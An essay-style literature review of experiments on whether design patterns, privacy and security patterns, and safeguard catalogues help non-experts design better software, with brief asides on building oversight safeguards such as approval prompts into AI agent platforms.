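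The obvious remedy was more participants, but few research groups can recruit enough programmers alone, so in 2011 several groups ran the experiment together. According to Freie Universität Berlin's *Replication of "PatMain"*, each group would find its own participants and analyse its own data before they all pooled their results. The early reports disagreed. FORRT's *A controlled experiment in maintenance*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three. The group in Madrid found results inconsistent with the original, and the group at Brigham Young University wrote that "the patterns question remains wide open". The Berlin group had one statistically significant result, which favoured the simpler drawing program over the one with patterns.

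*A Multi-Site Joint Replication of a Design Patterns Experiment* (Krein, Prechelt and colleagues, 2016) combined data from four universities with data from the earlier experiments. Its conclusions about Decorator and Abstract Factory draw on 126 participants from five universities and 12 companies. The effect of the patterns still differed from site to site, but participants' prior knowledge could explain much of the inconsistency. Decorator was better than the simpler design for programmers with at least some prior knowledge of the pattern. Abstract Factory was mostly equivalent to the simpler design, and programmers needed more knowledge or experience before it helped them.

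Krein and colleagues arrived at this explanation after looking through the data, so it is less certain than a prediction confirmed by a new experiment. It fits the Norwegian results, where Decorator and Observer saved time only after the course. It fits the Munich results less well, because Decorator helped engineers there as much before the course as after it.

Greg Wilson (2016), who reviewed the study for a website on software research, thought its conclusions about two patterns mattered less than its demonstration that researchers can test claims about software design rigorously. For passing on expertise, though, the conclusion about prior knowledge matters a good deal. If it is right, a team that adopts a pattern must make sure that the people who later take over the program know the pattern too. They may not need to know much, since a day of teaching in Norway was enough for Decorator,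 though not for Visitor.

### Do patterns help beginners?

Gamma and his co-authors promised that patterns would help a novice perform more like an expert. The experiments in Munich and Norway provide little evidence on whether they do, because most participants were professionals and all of them received designs that somebody else had made.

Bogner, Wagner and Zimmermann came closer to it in *On the Impact of Service-Oriented Patterns on Software Evolvability* (2019), at least in their choice of participants. They gave 69 bachelor's students a web shop built from separate services. Half the students received a version with four patterns, and half received one without. They had 90 minutes to make three changes, and both groups completed a similar number. The pattern group was 12% more efficient on average, but that difference could be due to chance, and the group had a clear advantage only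 on the third task. The students might have gained more in a longer session, but they too were changing a finished design rather than making their own.

Cheng Zhang and David Budgen reviewed the research up to the end of 2009 in *What Do We Know about the Effectiveness of Software Design Patterns?* (2012). They searched for studies of the 23 patterns in the 1994 book and found 611 candidate papers, but only ten reported formal experiments. The evidence did not firmly support the general claims people made for patterns, though it gave some support for their usefulness in maintenance. Fifteen years after the book appeared, researchers had barely tested whether patterns help novices learn to design, and some less formal observations suggested that they do not.

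Zhang and Budgen also asked experienced users which patterns they valued. They surveyed people whose papers on patterns they had found, received 206 usable answers, and published the results in 2013. People who write papers about patterns probably favour them, yet only three of the 23 patterns were widely regarded as valuable: Observer, Composite and Abstract Factory. About a quarter of the patterns had very low approval or worse.

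Experts in the survey valued Abstract Factory, but it brought most participants in the experiments no benefit. The experts may have been thinking of large programs that need new devices every year, while the participants added one device to a program of fewer than 700 lines. Or the pattern may help experts and not others, as Krein and colleagues suggest. Either way, popularity among experts is weak evidence that a pattern will help a newcomer. This applies to any catalogue compiled by asking experienced people what works for them.

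### Patterns as missing language features

Some programmers objected that many of the patterns should not exist. Peter Norvig, a computer scientist, argued in a set of slides that one use of patterns is to get around the limitations of a programming language. The book's examples are mostly in C++, and by Norvig's count, 16 of the 23 patterns become simpler or disappear in more flexible languages such as Lisp. Durusau (2013), in *Design Patterns in Dynamic Programming*, dates the slides to 5 May 1996, and Norvig repeats the count in a later talk, *Lisp*.

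The Strategy pattern shows what he meant. It lets a program switch between several ways of doing the same job, such as sorting a list. In the C++ of the 1990s, a programmer following the book would write a separate class, or template for objects, for each method. In Lisp, the programmer can pass the sorting method to the rest of the program as easily as a number, so the technique doesn't need a name and a chapter. In *On the Interaction of Object-Oriented Design Patterns and Programming Languages*, published the same year, Baumgartner, Läufer and Russo (1996) similarly complained that some patterns are distorted or too complicated because the language lacks the right constructs.

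*Design patterns of 1972* (2006), a post on the blog The Universe of Discourse, gives an example from the 1950s. Programmers writing in the machine's own instructions often needed the same operation in several places. They wrote the operation once, saved the state of the machine before jumping to it, and restored that state afterwards. This "subroutine" would have made a good pattern if someone had written it out with its problem and solution. The post argues that a patterns movement in 1960 would have trained programmers to carry out these steps by habit. Language designers did something much better by building subroutines into the language, so that programmers no longer had to think about the steps.

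Norvig's figure of 16 is less solid than its frequent repetition suggests. In *Advanced Programming Language Features for Executable Design Patterns*, Sullivan (2002) notes that Norvig's slides do not explain how he arrived at it. Sullivan examined the patterns in more detail, comparing the book's code with his own in a flexible language. Some patterns disappeared and some became simpler, as Norvig had said, but others stayed essentially the same. Builder, which separates the steps of constructing something from the form it takes, is on Norvig's list, yet Sullivan's basic version looks much like the C++ one, and the new language features help only with a more elaborate variant.

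The objection also affects how to read the experiments. The participants in Munich and Norway worked in C++, so some of their trouble with Visitor may come from the language rather than the idea behind the pattern. Norvig's list includes Visitor, Observer and Abstract Factory, which had poor or mixed results, but not Decorator, which had the most consistent benefits. Four patterns are too few to establish a connection, but the comparison suggests that a pattern is more likely to be worth using when it solves a design problem than when it makes up for a feature the tools lack.

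The case for building solutions in is even stronger for safeguards than for ordinary code. If a platform for building agents holds irreversible actions for approval by default, builders get the checkpoint without having read about it and have to take a deliberate step to remove it. But someone has to identify a recurring solution before anyone can build it in, and the blog post itself calls identifying patterns an important driver of progress in languages. Its example is Model-View-Controller, a pattern that separates a program's data from its display. Web-programming systems such as Ruby on Rails were providing it ready-made within a few years of readers telling the author that it was too complex for any language ever to absorb.

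A builder who uses a ready-made checkpoint still has to decide which actions need approval. A pattern helps with that decision by describing the context and the forces.

### Do the names help?

Defenders of patterns reply that a pattern is worth naming even if its code is trivial. A programmer who tells a colleague "the windows are Observers" explains in four words how the windows receive their data, why the code does not mention them, and how to add another. Norvig does not dispute this, and his own list of uses for patterns includes discussing, weighing and recording design trade-offs.

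Experiments give this reply some support. Prechelt and colleagues tested it at Karlsruhe in the first controlled experiment on software patterns. All the participants received well-commented programs that contained patterns. In some copies, the researchers added a few comments naming the patterns and the role each part of the code played in them. The program's design was the same for everyone, so any difference had to come from the names. Participants who had the extra comments made their changes faster or with fewer errors.

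*Replication of the first controlled experiment on the usefulness of design patterns* (Prechelt, Unger and Schmidt, 1997) reports a repeat of the test in the United States with 22 students from a university course on C++ and patterns. On one task, the students whose code named the patterns were faster and more accurate. Results on the other task were inconclusive, presumably because it was too hard for students with so little experience.

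These are better results than most patterns achieved as designs, and a few lines of comment take almost no effort to write. But the American students had just studied patterns, so the names already meant something to them. In Norway, the program documentation also named each pattern and explained the role of each part, but this did not help most of the people who had to work with Visitor. Even after the course, where they heard an explanation they liked, they could not use the pattern.

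## Did patterns help the designers of user interfaces?

Researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), who study how people use computers and how to design for them, took up patterns in the 1990s, encouraged by their apparent success among programmers. Most HCI patterns describe what a person sees and does, not the code behind it. A typical one is Progress Indicator, by the interface designer Jenifer Tidwell, which Dearden, Finlay and colleagues (2002) quote in *Using Pattern Languages in Participatory Design*. The problem is that someone waiting for a slow process cannot tell what it is doing. The solution is to show how far along it is and, if the program can work this out, what proportion is finished. Anyone who has watched a file download can judge this advice, without the programming knowledge needed to judge Visitor.

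### What the field wanted from patterns

Because ordinary people can read such entries, some researchers hoped to revive Alexander's aim of involving users in design, which software writers had mostly dropped. Dearden and Finlay's 2006 review describes several attempts. Thomas Erickson proposed patterns as a common language for everyone with a stake in a design, including its users. Jan Borchers wrote three sets of patterns for a multimedia exhibit, covering how to play blues music, how visitors interact with the exhibit, and its software. He thought that musicians, interface designers and programmers would follow each other's reasoning more easily if they all wrote it in the same form.

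Patterns were also meant to help with teaching. Borchers used them in two university courses, both to present design knowledge and as a way of working, and his experience suggested that students could understand the concept.

Patterns could also help a team record why it had chosen a design. Each pattern already includes reasons, so the team could cite the pattern and note only where and why its design differed. A later programmer could then tell whether the team had left out a safeguard, such as an approval prompt, on purpose or by accident. But Dearden and Finlay could not find a published example of how to set out the reasons for changing or rejecting a pattern.

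In practice, interface researchers mostly followed the programmers in writing patterns for fellow professionals. A 1999 workshop defined the goal of a pattern language as sharing successful solutions "among HCI professionals". Dearden and colleagues were an exception. They wrote one language for travel websites and another for online courses, and ran 13 exercises in which users sketched a site on paper with a facilitator's help. The participants ranged from a retired teacher who had never used the web to a trainee web designer. Most seemed to understand the patterns, though the facilitator sometimes had to explain a word. Some spent up to 90 seconds on an entry, while others appeared to look only at the pictures, which show the solution but not the forces.

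The researchers told people designing travel sites that they did not have to follow the patterns and that the illustrations were only examples. Dearden and Finlay report that early results from the project still suggested that people who use patterns may give them more authority than they deserve. Someone with no safety training who builds AI agents could likewise put too much trust in a safeguard that is neatly laid out but untested.

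Dearden and Finlay wrote that one of the most obvious weaknesses of the research was the lack of substantive evidence that patterns benefit real design work. They considered three evaluations notable but none conclusive: Borchers's courses, the exercises with users, and an experiment with designers. All three used simulated projects or coursework. Advocates claimed that patterns were better than other kinds of advice, such as guidelines, but none of the evaluations compared them, so even a clear success would show only that some advice is better than none.

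### Sixteen pairs of designers

The experiment with designers concerned ubiquitous computing, which means building computers, sensors and wireless connections into everyday objects and places. The technology had few proven designs. Chung, Hong and colleagues (2004), in *Development and Evaluation of Emerging Design Patterns for Ubiquitous Computing*, wrote 45 patterns for it, partly to offer good advice before bad habits became standard. Their example of a bad habit was the blue web link. Blue is one of the worst colours for links because of the structure of the human eye, but so many pages used it that people learned to expect it.

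They called their entries "pre-patterns" because designers and the public did not yet use the solutions widely. They tried to find at least two examples for each, one fewer than the rule of three requires. Twelve entries described kinds of application, seven dealt with connecting physical places to information, and eleven dealt with interaction through sensors and devices. The largest group, fifteen entries on privacy, included Limited Data Retention and Invisible Mode.

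Chung and colleagues believed theirs was the first controlled study of patterns with designers. In the first round, nine pairs of professionals or graduate students had 80 minutes to design a service that would use location data to help customers in a shopping mall. Four of the pairs had the pre-patterns. Three judges, who did not know which pairs had them, watched each pair present its design and rated it. The pairs with pre-patterns scored higher on average for creativity, completeness and quality, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

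For the second round, the researchers cut the set to 30 entries, made them easier to learn, and added reading time and a short quiz. They recruited seven new pairs and gave the pre-patterns to six of them. They compared these six with the seventh pair and the five pairs that had worked without pre-patterns in the first round. New judges rated their agreement with ten statements about each design. Few differences were significant at a more lenient threshold than usual, and those were mostly between experts and novices, not between pairs with and without pre-patterns.

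The table shows the judges' average ratings on a scale of 1 to 7.

| Rating | Experts with pre-patterns | Experts without | Novices with pre-patterns | Novices without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: creativity | 5.00 | 4.11 | 5.17 | 3.83 |
| Round 1: completeness | 5.33 | 5.11 | 5.50 | 4.00 |
| Round 1: quality | 4.50 | 4.89 | 4.83 | 4.00 |
| Round 2: helps me do tasks more quickly | 5.89 | 5.11 | 4.33 | 4.11 |
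| Round 2: useful at the mall | 5.56 | 4.78 | 3.78 | 4.33 |
| Round 2: makes product and store information more available | 5.33 | 5.33 | 4.11 | 4.78 |
| Round 2: would not compromise privacy | 3.67 | 4.89 | 4.78 | 4.11 |

In the first round, novices seemed to benefit more than experts. In the second round, novices with pre-patterns scored lower than novices without them on seven of the ten statements, while experts with pre-patterns scored at least as high as experts without them on nine. Experts without pre-patterns outscored novices with them on all ten. Chung and colleagues suggest that experience matters more than patterns, and that experts benefit more from patterns because they know how to apply them. This agrees with the later finding that programmers needed some prior knowledge of Decorator to benefit from it. But each figure in the table averages only two or three pairs, so one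 unusually good pair could have produced the difference. The five reused pairs, unlike the new pairs, had also spent half an hour criticising another design before they began.

The session recordings show more clearly how pre-patterns might help. One pair without them spent a long time working out what a map of the user's surroundings should display, which the entry Active Map already covered. Two professionals without them designed an efficient shopping assistant, until one of them objected, "I kind of just want to wander around." The entry Serendipity in Exploration covers this problem, and one pair in the second round drew on it when they said that their service should not behave like a pushy salesperson. These observations come from the people who wrote the pre-patterns, but they are specific and plausible. They suggest that a catalogue can help designers spot a known problem before they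 are halfway through the work.

The pattern names had helped programmers in Karlsruhe but were less useful here. In the first round, designers rarely said them aloud and pointed at pictures instead. They did talk about "pages", "cookies" and "bookmarks", which they knew from the web. In the second round they used the new names more, and one pair wrote them beside its sketches.

In a larger experiment in 2006, Saponas, Prabaker and colleagues gave 44 designers two hours to brainstorm and design for the home of the future. Their paper, *The impact of pre-patterns on the design of digital home applications*, concludes that designers adopt pre-patterns easily and that pre-patterns can affect even the earliest stages of design. This is good evidence that designers will use such a collection, even in an unfamiliar field, but weaker evidence that patterns transfer knowledge, because a pattern can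 influence a design without improving it.

### The privacy patterns that designers ignored

Privacy is the part of the 2004 experiment that most resembles safety. Nearly all the pairs in the first round noticed that tracking shoppers raises privacy questions, struggled with them for a while, then set them aside to work on the main features. A third of the catalogue was about privacy, but Chung and colleagues reported that no pair used those entries "in any meaningful way".

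They offered three reasons. The general entries, which designers read first, did not emphasise privacy enough. The privacy entries were abstract and hard to illustrate, but designers leafed through the collection looking for pictures of solutions. Privacy also becomes concrete only in a particular task, so an entry that discusses it in general gives a designer little to use.

The researchers then improved the set, gave people more time to read it and tested them to make sure they knew it. In the second round, four of the six pairs with pre-patterns talked about privacy, but only one pair used any of the privacy entries directly, and it used three.

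*Privacy Patterns for Online Interactions*, a later draft paper by Romanosky, Acquisti and colleagues, says that Chung and colleagues had demonstrated how "their privacy patterns accelerated the development process" and led to a better overall design. The 2004 paper contains no such result. The mistake is surprising because Jason Hong co-wrote both papers. The draft may have applied the researchers' favourable impressions of the whole collection to the privacy entries. A reader who relied on the later paper would think that privacy patterns had passed a test when designers had barely used them.

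Iachello and Abowd (2005) report the result correctly in *An Evaluation Of The Comprehensibility and Usability Of a Design Method*, but they attribute to Chung and colleagues the view that patterns may not suit requirements such as privacy at all. Chung and colleagues made the narrower point that people expect privacy and security as part of some other task, so designers naturally begin with that task.

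Iachello and Abowd proposed a method rather than ready-made solutions. Designers weigh an application's usefulness against its burden on privacy, then justify each choice. In a pilot, two pairs of students designed a phone service for finding friends. The pair that used the method identified three threats to privacy or security, and the pair that chose not to use it identified none. Both pairs' choices overlapped little with an expert's, by 27% with the method and 21% without, and prompting people to look for threats did not make them design like an expert. Two pairs are too few to show which approach is better.

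Agent builders are in much the same position as the designers of the mall service. Customers want the agent to finish its work, and they expect oversight to come with it. Builders who open a catalogue while designing the agent's main functions may never reach a separate chapter on oversight. Chung and colleagues' first reason suggests putting safeguards in the entries that builders will read anyway. An entry on letting an agent manage files, for example, would include the recycle bin and the approval prompt.

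### Why interest outlasted use

Erik Stolterman, a design researcher, observed in the blog post *pattern language and hci* (2012) that the idea of pattern languages in design had never fully succeeded or gone away, and that new people kept discovering it and trying to apply it. He and his doctoral student Yue Pan were then interviewing people who had written patterns. In their study, published in 2013, they asked 14 specialists why pattern languages keep attracting interest yet are little used. Such specialists are well placed to explain the interest, but they know less about why working designers don't use the pattern catalogues they have.

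Part of the answer may be that researchers had more reason to write new patterns than to improve existing ones. Dearden and Finlay point out that some workshops required a new pattern or language for admission, and that universities reward new publications. Few people had an incentive to evaluate an existing language, and copyright made it unclear whether they could publish a better version. As a result, several authors described the same solution under different names, although the field wanted a shared vocabulary. Tidwell's Step-by-Step Instructions, Martijn van Welie's Wizard and van Duyne's Process Funnel are essentially the same pattern.

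Privacy advice had a similar history. In his dissertation, *Privacy and Proportionality*, Iachello (2006) wrote that designers of ubiquitous computing had hardly adopted general privacy methods and guidelines, and that even the research groups that published them had rarely followed them up. Advice about specific applications and mistakes was better received.

Dearden and Finlay cite another difficulty, raised by Sally Fincher, a computer scientist who studied how authors identify and organise patterns. She argued that interface design was a young field with too few varied examples of good work, so authors might base patterns on weak ones. Alexander could compare courtyards built over many centuries and look for what the good ones had in common, but an author with three similar examples cannot tell which of their shared features matter.

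Suppose every known use of an approval prompt comes from tools for programmers. The prompt may work there because programmers can read the commands they are approving. An author who has seen only these tools may leave that condition out of the pattern, and a builder may then copy the prompt into an agent for accountants, who may not understand the commands. Three known uses would satisfy the rule of three without revealing this problem. To find it, the author would need examples with different users and tasks, including some where the prompt failed.

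Authors who write pre-patterns accept this risk so that they can give advice early. They have the strongest reason to do so when a bad solution is about to become standard, as blue links did. But they should mark the solution as provisional, as Chung and colleagues did by calling their entries pre-patterns rather than patterns.

### Dark patterns

Some well-meant patterns dealt mainly with appearances. A 2003 collection of web patterns by van Duyne, Landay and Hong (Landay and Hong also worked on the pre-patterns) includes six entries on "Building Trust and Credibility". A dishonest shop could follow all six. Dearden and Finlay object that the entries concentrate on a site's appearance and its statements of trustworthiness, and do not try to address how the organisation behind it behaves.

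Dark patterns are designs that trick or pressure people into choices they did not intend. The designer Harry Brignull began collecting and naming them on a website in 2010. *Privacy Starts with UI* (Maloku, Klymenko and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research, gives examples such as "hidden legalese" and "privacy zuckering", which means manipulating people into disclosing more than they intended. Lawmakers adopted the term. Two US senators introduced a bill against "dark patterns" in 2019, and in 2020 California voters amended the state's privacy law so that agreement obtained through dark patterns does not count as consent.

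This catalogue probably spread so much further than the helpful ones partly because of its audience. Collections of good designs are useful mainly to people designing something, while a collection of tricks is useful to anyone who has fallen for one, and to the journalists and officials who hear their complaints. Listing bad designs was not enough by itself, since programmers already had "AntiPatterns", which describe common mistakes and how to repair them, and Dearden and Finlay found in 2006 that these had attracted little attention in interface design. An AntiPattern describes a designer's error, but Brignull's names describe things that companies do to their customers, so people have a reason to repeat the names.

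Dark patterns are also easy to recognise without knowing how a company designed its website. An official who visits the site can see, for example, that accepting all tracking takes one click and refusing it takes five. Researchers have searched about 11,000 shopping sites for such designs. By contrast, someone who wants to use a helpful pattern has to understand the problem, adapt the solution and build it.

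These explanations are inferences from a single case, but the second suggests that overseers can spot a harmful design more easily than they can confirm that a safeguard works. An inspector who finds a hidden "refuse" button has found the problem, but finding an approval prompt doesn't show whether people read it and sometimes say no, which they must do for it to help.

Naming deceptive designs has not made them disappear either. Maloku and colleagues cite research that found manipulative consent banners on more than half of popular websites. The designers they interviewed often recognised a deceptive design but went along with it because of deadlines, managers or the fear of slowing down the team. A catalogue can help such designers explain what is wrong with a design, but it can't give them the authority to refuse it.

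### A privacy catalogue from 2026

Naming a bad design also does not show a designer what to build instead. Maloku and colleagues wanted to provide that advice, so they reviewed 102 publications and interviewed 15 practitioners. Some of the practitioners described guessing, borrowing from competitors or repeating what they had done last time. None named a source they followed for privacy, though they were interested in having one.

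The resulting catalogue contains eight patterns. Each covers a kind of screen where people make privacy decisions and shows what a good version looks like. A companion library provides templates for Figma, a common tool for drawing interfaces. The catalogue therefore avoids two of the weaknesses that Chung and colleagues saw in their privacy entries, which were abstract and had few useful pictures.

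To validate the catalogue, the researchers presented drafts to 11 people in two workshops. They revised it in response to comments, then asked the participants to rate it in an online survey. The ratings of its content, structure and usefulness were generally high. The researchers call the catalogue "expert-validated", but five of the 11 had only entry-level or hobby experience of design, and all of them had attended the workshops that shaped it. The workshops consisted of a presentation and a discussion, so nobody tested whether designers would produce interfaces that protected privacy better with the catalogue than without it.

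The 2004 experiment shows why that test is necessary. In its second round, 11 of the 12 designers who had the pre-patterns expected them to help with future work. One described them as "almost like a checklist" with which "you can cover all of your bases". But five of the six pairs had not directly used any of the privacy patterns.

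## Can patterns carry security expertise to people who lack it?

Software security is the closest precedent for a catalogue of oversight patterns. A security pattern describes a recurring problem and a proven solution, and its authors usually recommend it to designers who, like most designers, are not security specialists. Arora, Larios Vargas and colleagues (2021) describe a "vast knowledge gap" between security experts and development teams in *Secure Software Engineering in the Financial Services*, and consider it unrealistic to expect developers to become experts too.

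Security failures can also stay hidden for a long time. Users notice when a progress bar stops in the wrong place, but an online shop that stores passwords carelessly works as usual until somebody steals them. A safeguard can also be present but useless. Van den Berghe, Yskout and Joosen (2018) point out in *Security Patterns 2.0* that asking users to prove who they are achieves little if an attacker can easily get round the check. An approval prompt that nobody reads, or that the agent can bypass, fails in the same way.

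Security patterns have been more popular with researchers than with practitioners. In *Security Patterns*, Javan Jafari and Rasoolzadegan (2018) found 403 relevant papers from 1997, when the first appeared, to 2017. Yet in a survey of Chinese practitioners cited by van den Berghe and colleagues, just over 20% had ever used a security pattern.

### A pattern for staying logged in

The Security Session pattern describes how a website, such as an online bank, can ask a customer for a password once and then let them view several pages without asking again. After the customer logs in, the program creates a "session", a record of what the customer may do, and gives it an identifier. The customer's browser sends the identifier with every later request, so the program can look up the customer's rights.

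A security expert would see that anyone who obtains a customer's session identifier can act as that customer. If the bank numbers its sessions in order, an attacker who logs in and receives number 1003 can try 1002. According to van den Berghe and colleagues, the pattern mentions that identifiers should be hard to guess but doesn't explain how to make them so, and it barely mentions that they must stay secret. A designer without security training might scramble the numbers with a simple formula and believe that this followed the advice. Customers would still stay logged in, so the designer would see no sign of a problem.

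The related Authenticator pattern, which covers the login itself, leaves similar gaps. A designer who follows it verifies each user's identity before issuing a proof of identity, but gets no guidance on how to store the information used for checking or when to check the proof again. Some of these questions are answered in the patterns it links to, but using those means more work for the designer. Van den Berghe and colleagues also complain that security patterns in general leave readers to work out which attackers the patterns protect against. For example, a login does little to stop a dishonest employee, who already has a valid password.

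### Thirty-two teams design a bank

In *Do security patterns really help designers?* (2015), Koen Yskout, Riccardo Scandariato and Wouter Joosen tested whether security patterns help non-specialists. Thirty-two teams of master's students on a software architecture course worked on the design of a banking system of realistic size, some with security patterns and others without. The researchers could not detect a difference between the two groups in the security of their designs or in their productivity. The teams nevertheless preferred to work with patterns.

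This experiment comes closer to measuring knowledge transfer than the maintenance experiments with programmers, because the students made their own designs and the researchers judged how secure those designs were. Its results give little support to the hope that a catalogue can make up for missing expertise.

But the experiment could have missed a real difference. Each team provides only one design to judge, so there are 32 data points, and teams differ a lot for reasons unrelated to patterns. Suppose that 16 teams had patterns and 16 did not. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if the average team with patterns did better than about 85% of the teams without them. If the average team with patterns did better than 69% of the others, which could still be a worthwhile benefit, an experiment of this size would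 miss the difference about seven times in ten. The result is therefore evidence against a very large improvement, but it doesn't rule out a moderate improvement or moderate harm.

To show that patterns make no practical difference, researchers would have to decide what difference is too small to matter, then show that the data rule out anything larger. This takes more participants than most experiments on software design have. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022), 45 students each used one of two versions of STRIDE, a Microsoft method for listing the threats to a system. The researchers found no significant difference in the students' precision or productivity, but could not show that the versions were equivalent.

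If security patterns helped the bank designers only a little, one reason may be that the other teams already knew many of the solutions. Most web applications have logins and sessions, including those whose designers have never read a pattern catalogue, and anyone who has used an online bank knows that it needs a login.

Yskout and Joosen suggested another reason three years later, in their paper with van den Berghe. They had the impression that most security patterns show how to organise a security feature so that it is easy to maintain, while designers most need help avoiding mistakes that let attackers in. Teams with such patterns could produce tidier designs with the same weaknesses. They offered this as an opinion and did not test it, but it fits the gaps they found in Security Session.

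### Choosing the right entry

A designer has to find the right pattern among dozens before it can help. Some authors had proposed making this easier by adding notes to the patterns, and Yskout, Scandariato and Joosen tested the idea in *Does organizing security patterns focus architectural choices?* (2012). They asked 90 master's students to make a software design more secure by applying security patterns. The notes reduced the number of patterns the students had to consider for each problem, but not the time they spent choosing.

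Shortening the list of candidates did not make the catalogue quicker to use, which matters for a builder who has only an afternoon to add safeguards to an agent. Reading the notes may have taken as much time as they saved. Or the students may have used the saved time to compare the remaining candidates more carefully, which would be good if they then chose better.

*Growing a Pattern Language (for Security)* reports that sorting a collection of 96 security patterns into categories did not help people choose among them, because each category still contained several related patterns. Its authors instead linked individual patterns to one another, as Alexander had done. They also found that drawing a diagram of the links helped them design the language, so drawing one may be worthwhile for authors even if readers never study it.

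### Two favourable comparisons

Patterns did better in a study of a narrower task. *Evaluation of the Pattern-based method for Secure Development (PbSD)* (2012) concerns database authorisation, the rules for who may see or change which information. For example, a hospital might let a nurse read the medication column of a patient table, but only in the rows for patients on the nurse's own ward. Some participants specified such rules with a pattern-based method, while others wrote them directly in SQL, the standard database language, and in a related feature of Oracle's database software.

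Participants who used the pattern-based method made better specifications for whole tables, columns and rows. They also finished sooner and found their method clearer and easier to use. But this method includes much more than patterns. It guides the designer through the organisation's security policy, enforces the policy, verifies that the design complies, and generates the database structure. The experiment shows that the whole method worked better than writing the rules by hand. According to the paper's abstract, further studies are needed to find out whether patterns in general have similar benefits.

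Pedraza-García, Noël and colleagues (2016), in *Mitigating Security Threats Using Tactics and Patterns*, compared patterns with architectural tactics. A tactic is a broad strategy, such as limiting access, and leaves the designer to work out the details that a pattern would provide. Forty undergraduates used one or the other to improve the design of a simple tsunami alert system. The students with patterns averaged 3.0 on a scale of 1 to 5 for how well they dealt with security threats, and those with tactics averaged 1.9.

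This is the kind of comparison that Dearden and Finlay could not find in interface design, and it suggests that detailed advice is better for beginners than general principles. Earlier results with professionals had suggested the opposite, so Pedraza-García and colleagues infer that novices benefit more from detail. That is hard to reconcile with the experiments on Decorator and on designs for a shopping mall, in which people with some knowledge seemed to gain more from patterns, but those experiments made a different comparison. Beginners may find patterns more useful than tactics and still get less out of them than an expert would.

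The experiment had no group that worked without advice. The two groups also followed different procedures. The group with patterns first worked through "misuse activities", ways an attacker could abuse the system, and this may have helped as much as the patterns did.

### Suggestions beside the text

The strongest evidence in favour of written security knowledge comes from *Identifying the Implied*, by Riaz, King and colleagues. They studied an earlier stage of the work, when a team writes down what a system must do. A hospital's list of requirements might say that staff can view a patient's discharge instructions. This implies that only certain staff should see the instructions and that the system should record who looked at them. Someone without security training can easily miss these implications because the sentence doesn't mention security.

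Riaz and colleagues had developed a process called Security Discoverer, which uses machine learning to identify what each sentence implies and then suggests suitable templates. A template is a security requirement with blanks for the person, the action and the information. One requires the system to make a record every time a given user performs a given action on sensitive information. It also refers the reader to a second template, which forbids anyone to alter the record, and this reference serves the same purpose as a link in a pattern language. The 19 templates came from an analysis of about 11,000 sentences in healthcare documents. They are simpler than patterns, because they specify what a system must do but not how to build it, and they do not discuss forces.

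The researchers ran an experiment with the suggested templates in North Carolina and then repeated it there, in Italy and in Costa Rica. Altogether, 205 graduate students read a short description of a system and wrote down its security requirements. Of these, 111 saw suggested templates beside each sentence, and the other 94 had to identify the requirements themselves. The researchers compared the answers with a list they had prepared in advance.

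Across all four experiments, students with templates found 46% of the requirements on the list, compared with 25% for students without them. A larger share of what the students with templates wrote was relevant (89% against 62%), and it scored higher for quality (3.2 against 2.3 on a scale of 1 to 5). The table shows how much higher they scored in each experiment, with a dagger marking statistically significant differences.

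| Experiment | Students | Coverage of the list (percentage points) | Relevance (percentage points) | Quality (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina, 2013 | 50 | +27† | +5 | −0.03 |
| Trento, Italy, 2014 | 32 | +11 | +29† | +0.44 |
| North Carolina, 2014 | 107 | +20† | +37† | +1.38† |
| Costa Rica, 2015 | 16 | +27† | +12 | +0.58 |

Every student, with or without templates, had four pages of reference material, including 40 example requirements that the researchers had made from the same templates. Both groups therefore had much of the same knowledge, but the group with templates saw it beside the sentence to which it applied. The effect shows in the record-keeping requirement, where almost everyone in both groups wrote that the system should record what users do. Such a record is poor evidence of an intrusion if the intruder can edit it. Almost everyone with templates considered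 protecting it from changes, and almost everyone without them ignored this.

The scores may exaggerate the benefit. The researchers prepared their list of good requirements by going through the sentences and selecting templates, much as the students with templates did, so the list favoured answers in that form. They would have added any good requirement they had overlooked, but they judged that none of the 205 students had written one. They could also tell from an answer's wording which group it came from. As they acknowledge, a student could score well by accepting every suggestion without thinking.

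To check for this, they mixed irrelevant suggestions into the last two experiments. In North Carolina, 26 of the 55 students with templates chose at least one. In Costa Rica all nine did, choosing eight each on average, even though they had three hours and the exercise counted for a quarter of their course grade. Their instructions to find as many requirements as they could may explain some of this. The students left out many of the irrelevant suggestions, but students clearly still accept some wrong advice when it appears among good advice.

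Even with the right templates beside the text, students missed more than half of the requirements on the list. Hardly any students in either group wrote requirements for keeping the healthcare systems available. The templates helped non-specialists find more of what an expert would look for, but a team relying on these students would still have needed an expert.

Riaz and colleagues also report an experiment by De Gramatica and colleagues in which practitioners assessed security risks. Non-specialists with a catalogue of threats and safeguards did about as well as specialists without one, which is close to what *Design Patterns* had promised novices. But Riaz and colleagues overstate the results of the research as a whole. They write that every experiment except Zhang and Budgen's, which was actually a review, showed that patterns or catalogues improve novices' performance. Yet in the previous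 sentence they cite the banking study, which detected no improvement.

### Seventy programmers and a structural mistake

A designer who has chosen the right pattern still has to implement it correctly. Cunha and Pombo (2023), in *Automated Reusable Tests for Mitigating Secure Pattern Interpretation Errors*, examined how 70 junior programmers implemented secure patterns. All had a bachelor's degree and knew about programming with patterns, but none had implemented a secure pattern before.

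The first of their three tasks used Secure Factory, a relative of the Abstract Factory pattern. When one part of a program requests an object, the factory checks the requester's credentials and selects which version to supply. In this task the object was a user's profile. Its owner was supposed to receive all of it, and everyone else only the public parts.

Almost all the programs supplied the right information. But many of the programmers did not arrange their code as the pattern requires, and only about two-thirds could explain the pattern afterwards. They did better with the second pattern, Secure Chain of Responsibility, in which a request passes from one piece of code to the next until it reaches one that the user has permission to run. Cunha and Pombo attribute the improvement to practice. The third pattern, Secure Builder Factory, was the most complicated, and the programmers understood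 it least.

A mistake in a program's structure is likely to cause trouble later, even if the program now shows the right information to the right people. Secure Factory keeps the security decision in one place, so a programmer who adds a new way to request profiles has to go through the same check. If the decision is scattered through the program, the next programmer may forget to include it. Cunha and Pombo counted departures from the pattern but did not try to attack the programs, so they did not measure this risk.

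Cunha and Pombo's remedy was a set of automated tests that any project can reuse. Programmers label the parts of their code that play each role in the pattern, such as the factory and the method that supplies the object. The tests check that all the parts exist and fit together correctly. The researchers gave the tests to the same 70 programmers and asked them to label their code, without telling them what they had done wrong the first time. The new versions had no structural errors.

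This result is less impressive because the tests check for the same errors that the researchers then counted. Anyone who kept working until the tests passed was bound to do well. The study also had no comparison group to show how much a second attempt alone would have helped. Still, a programmer who passes the tests has at least built the structure that the pattern describes, and a written entry alone did not achieve that.

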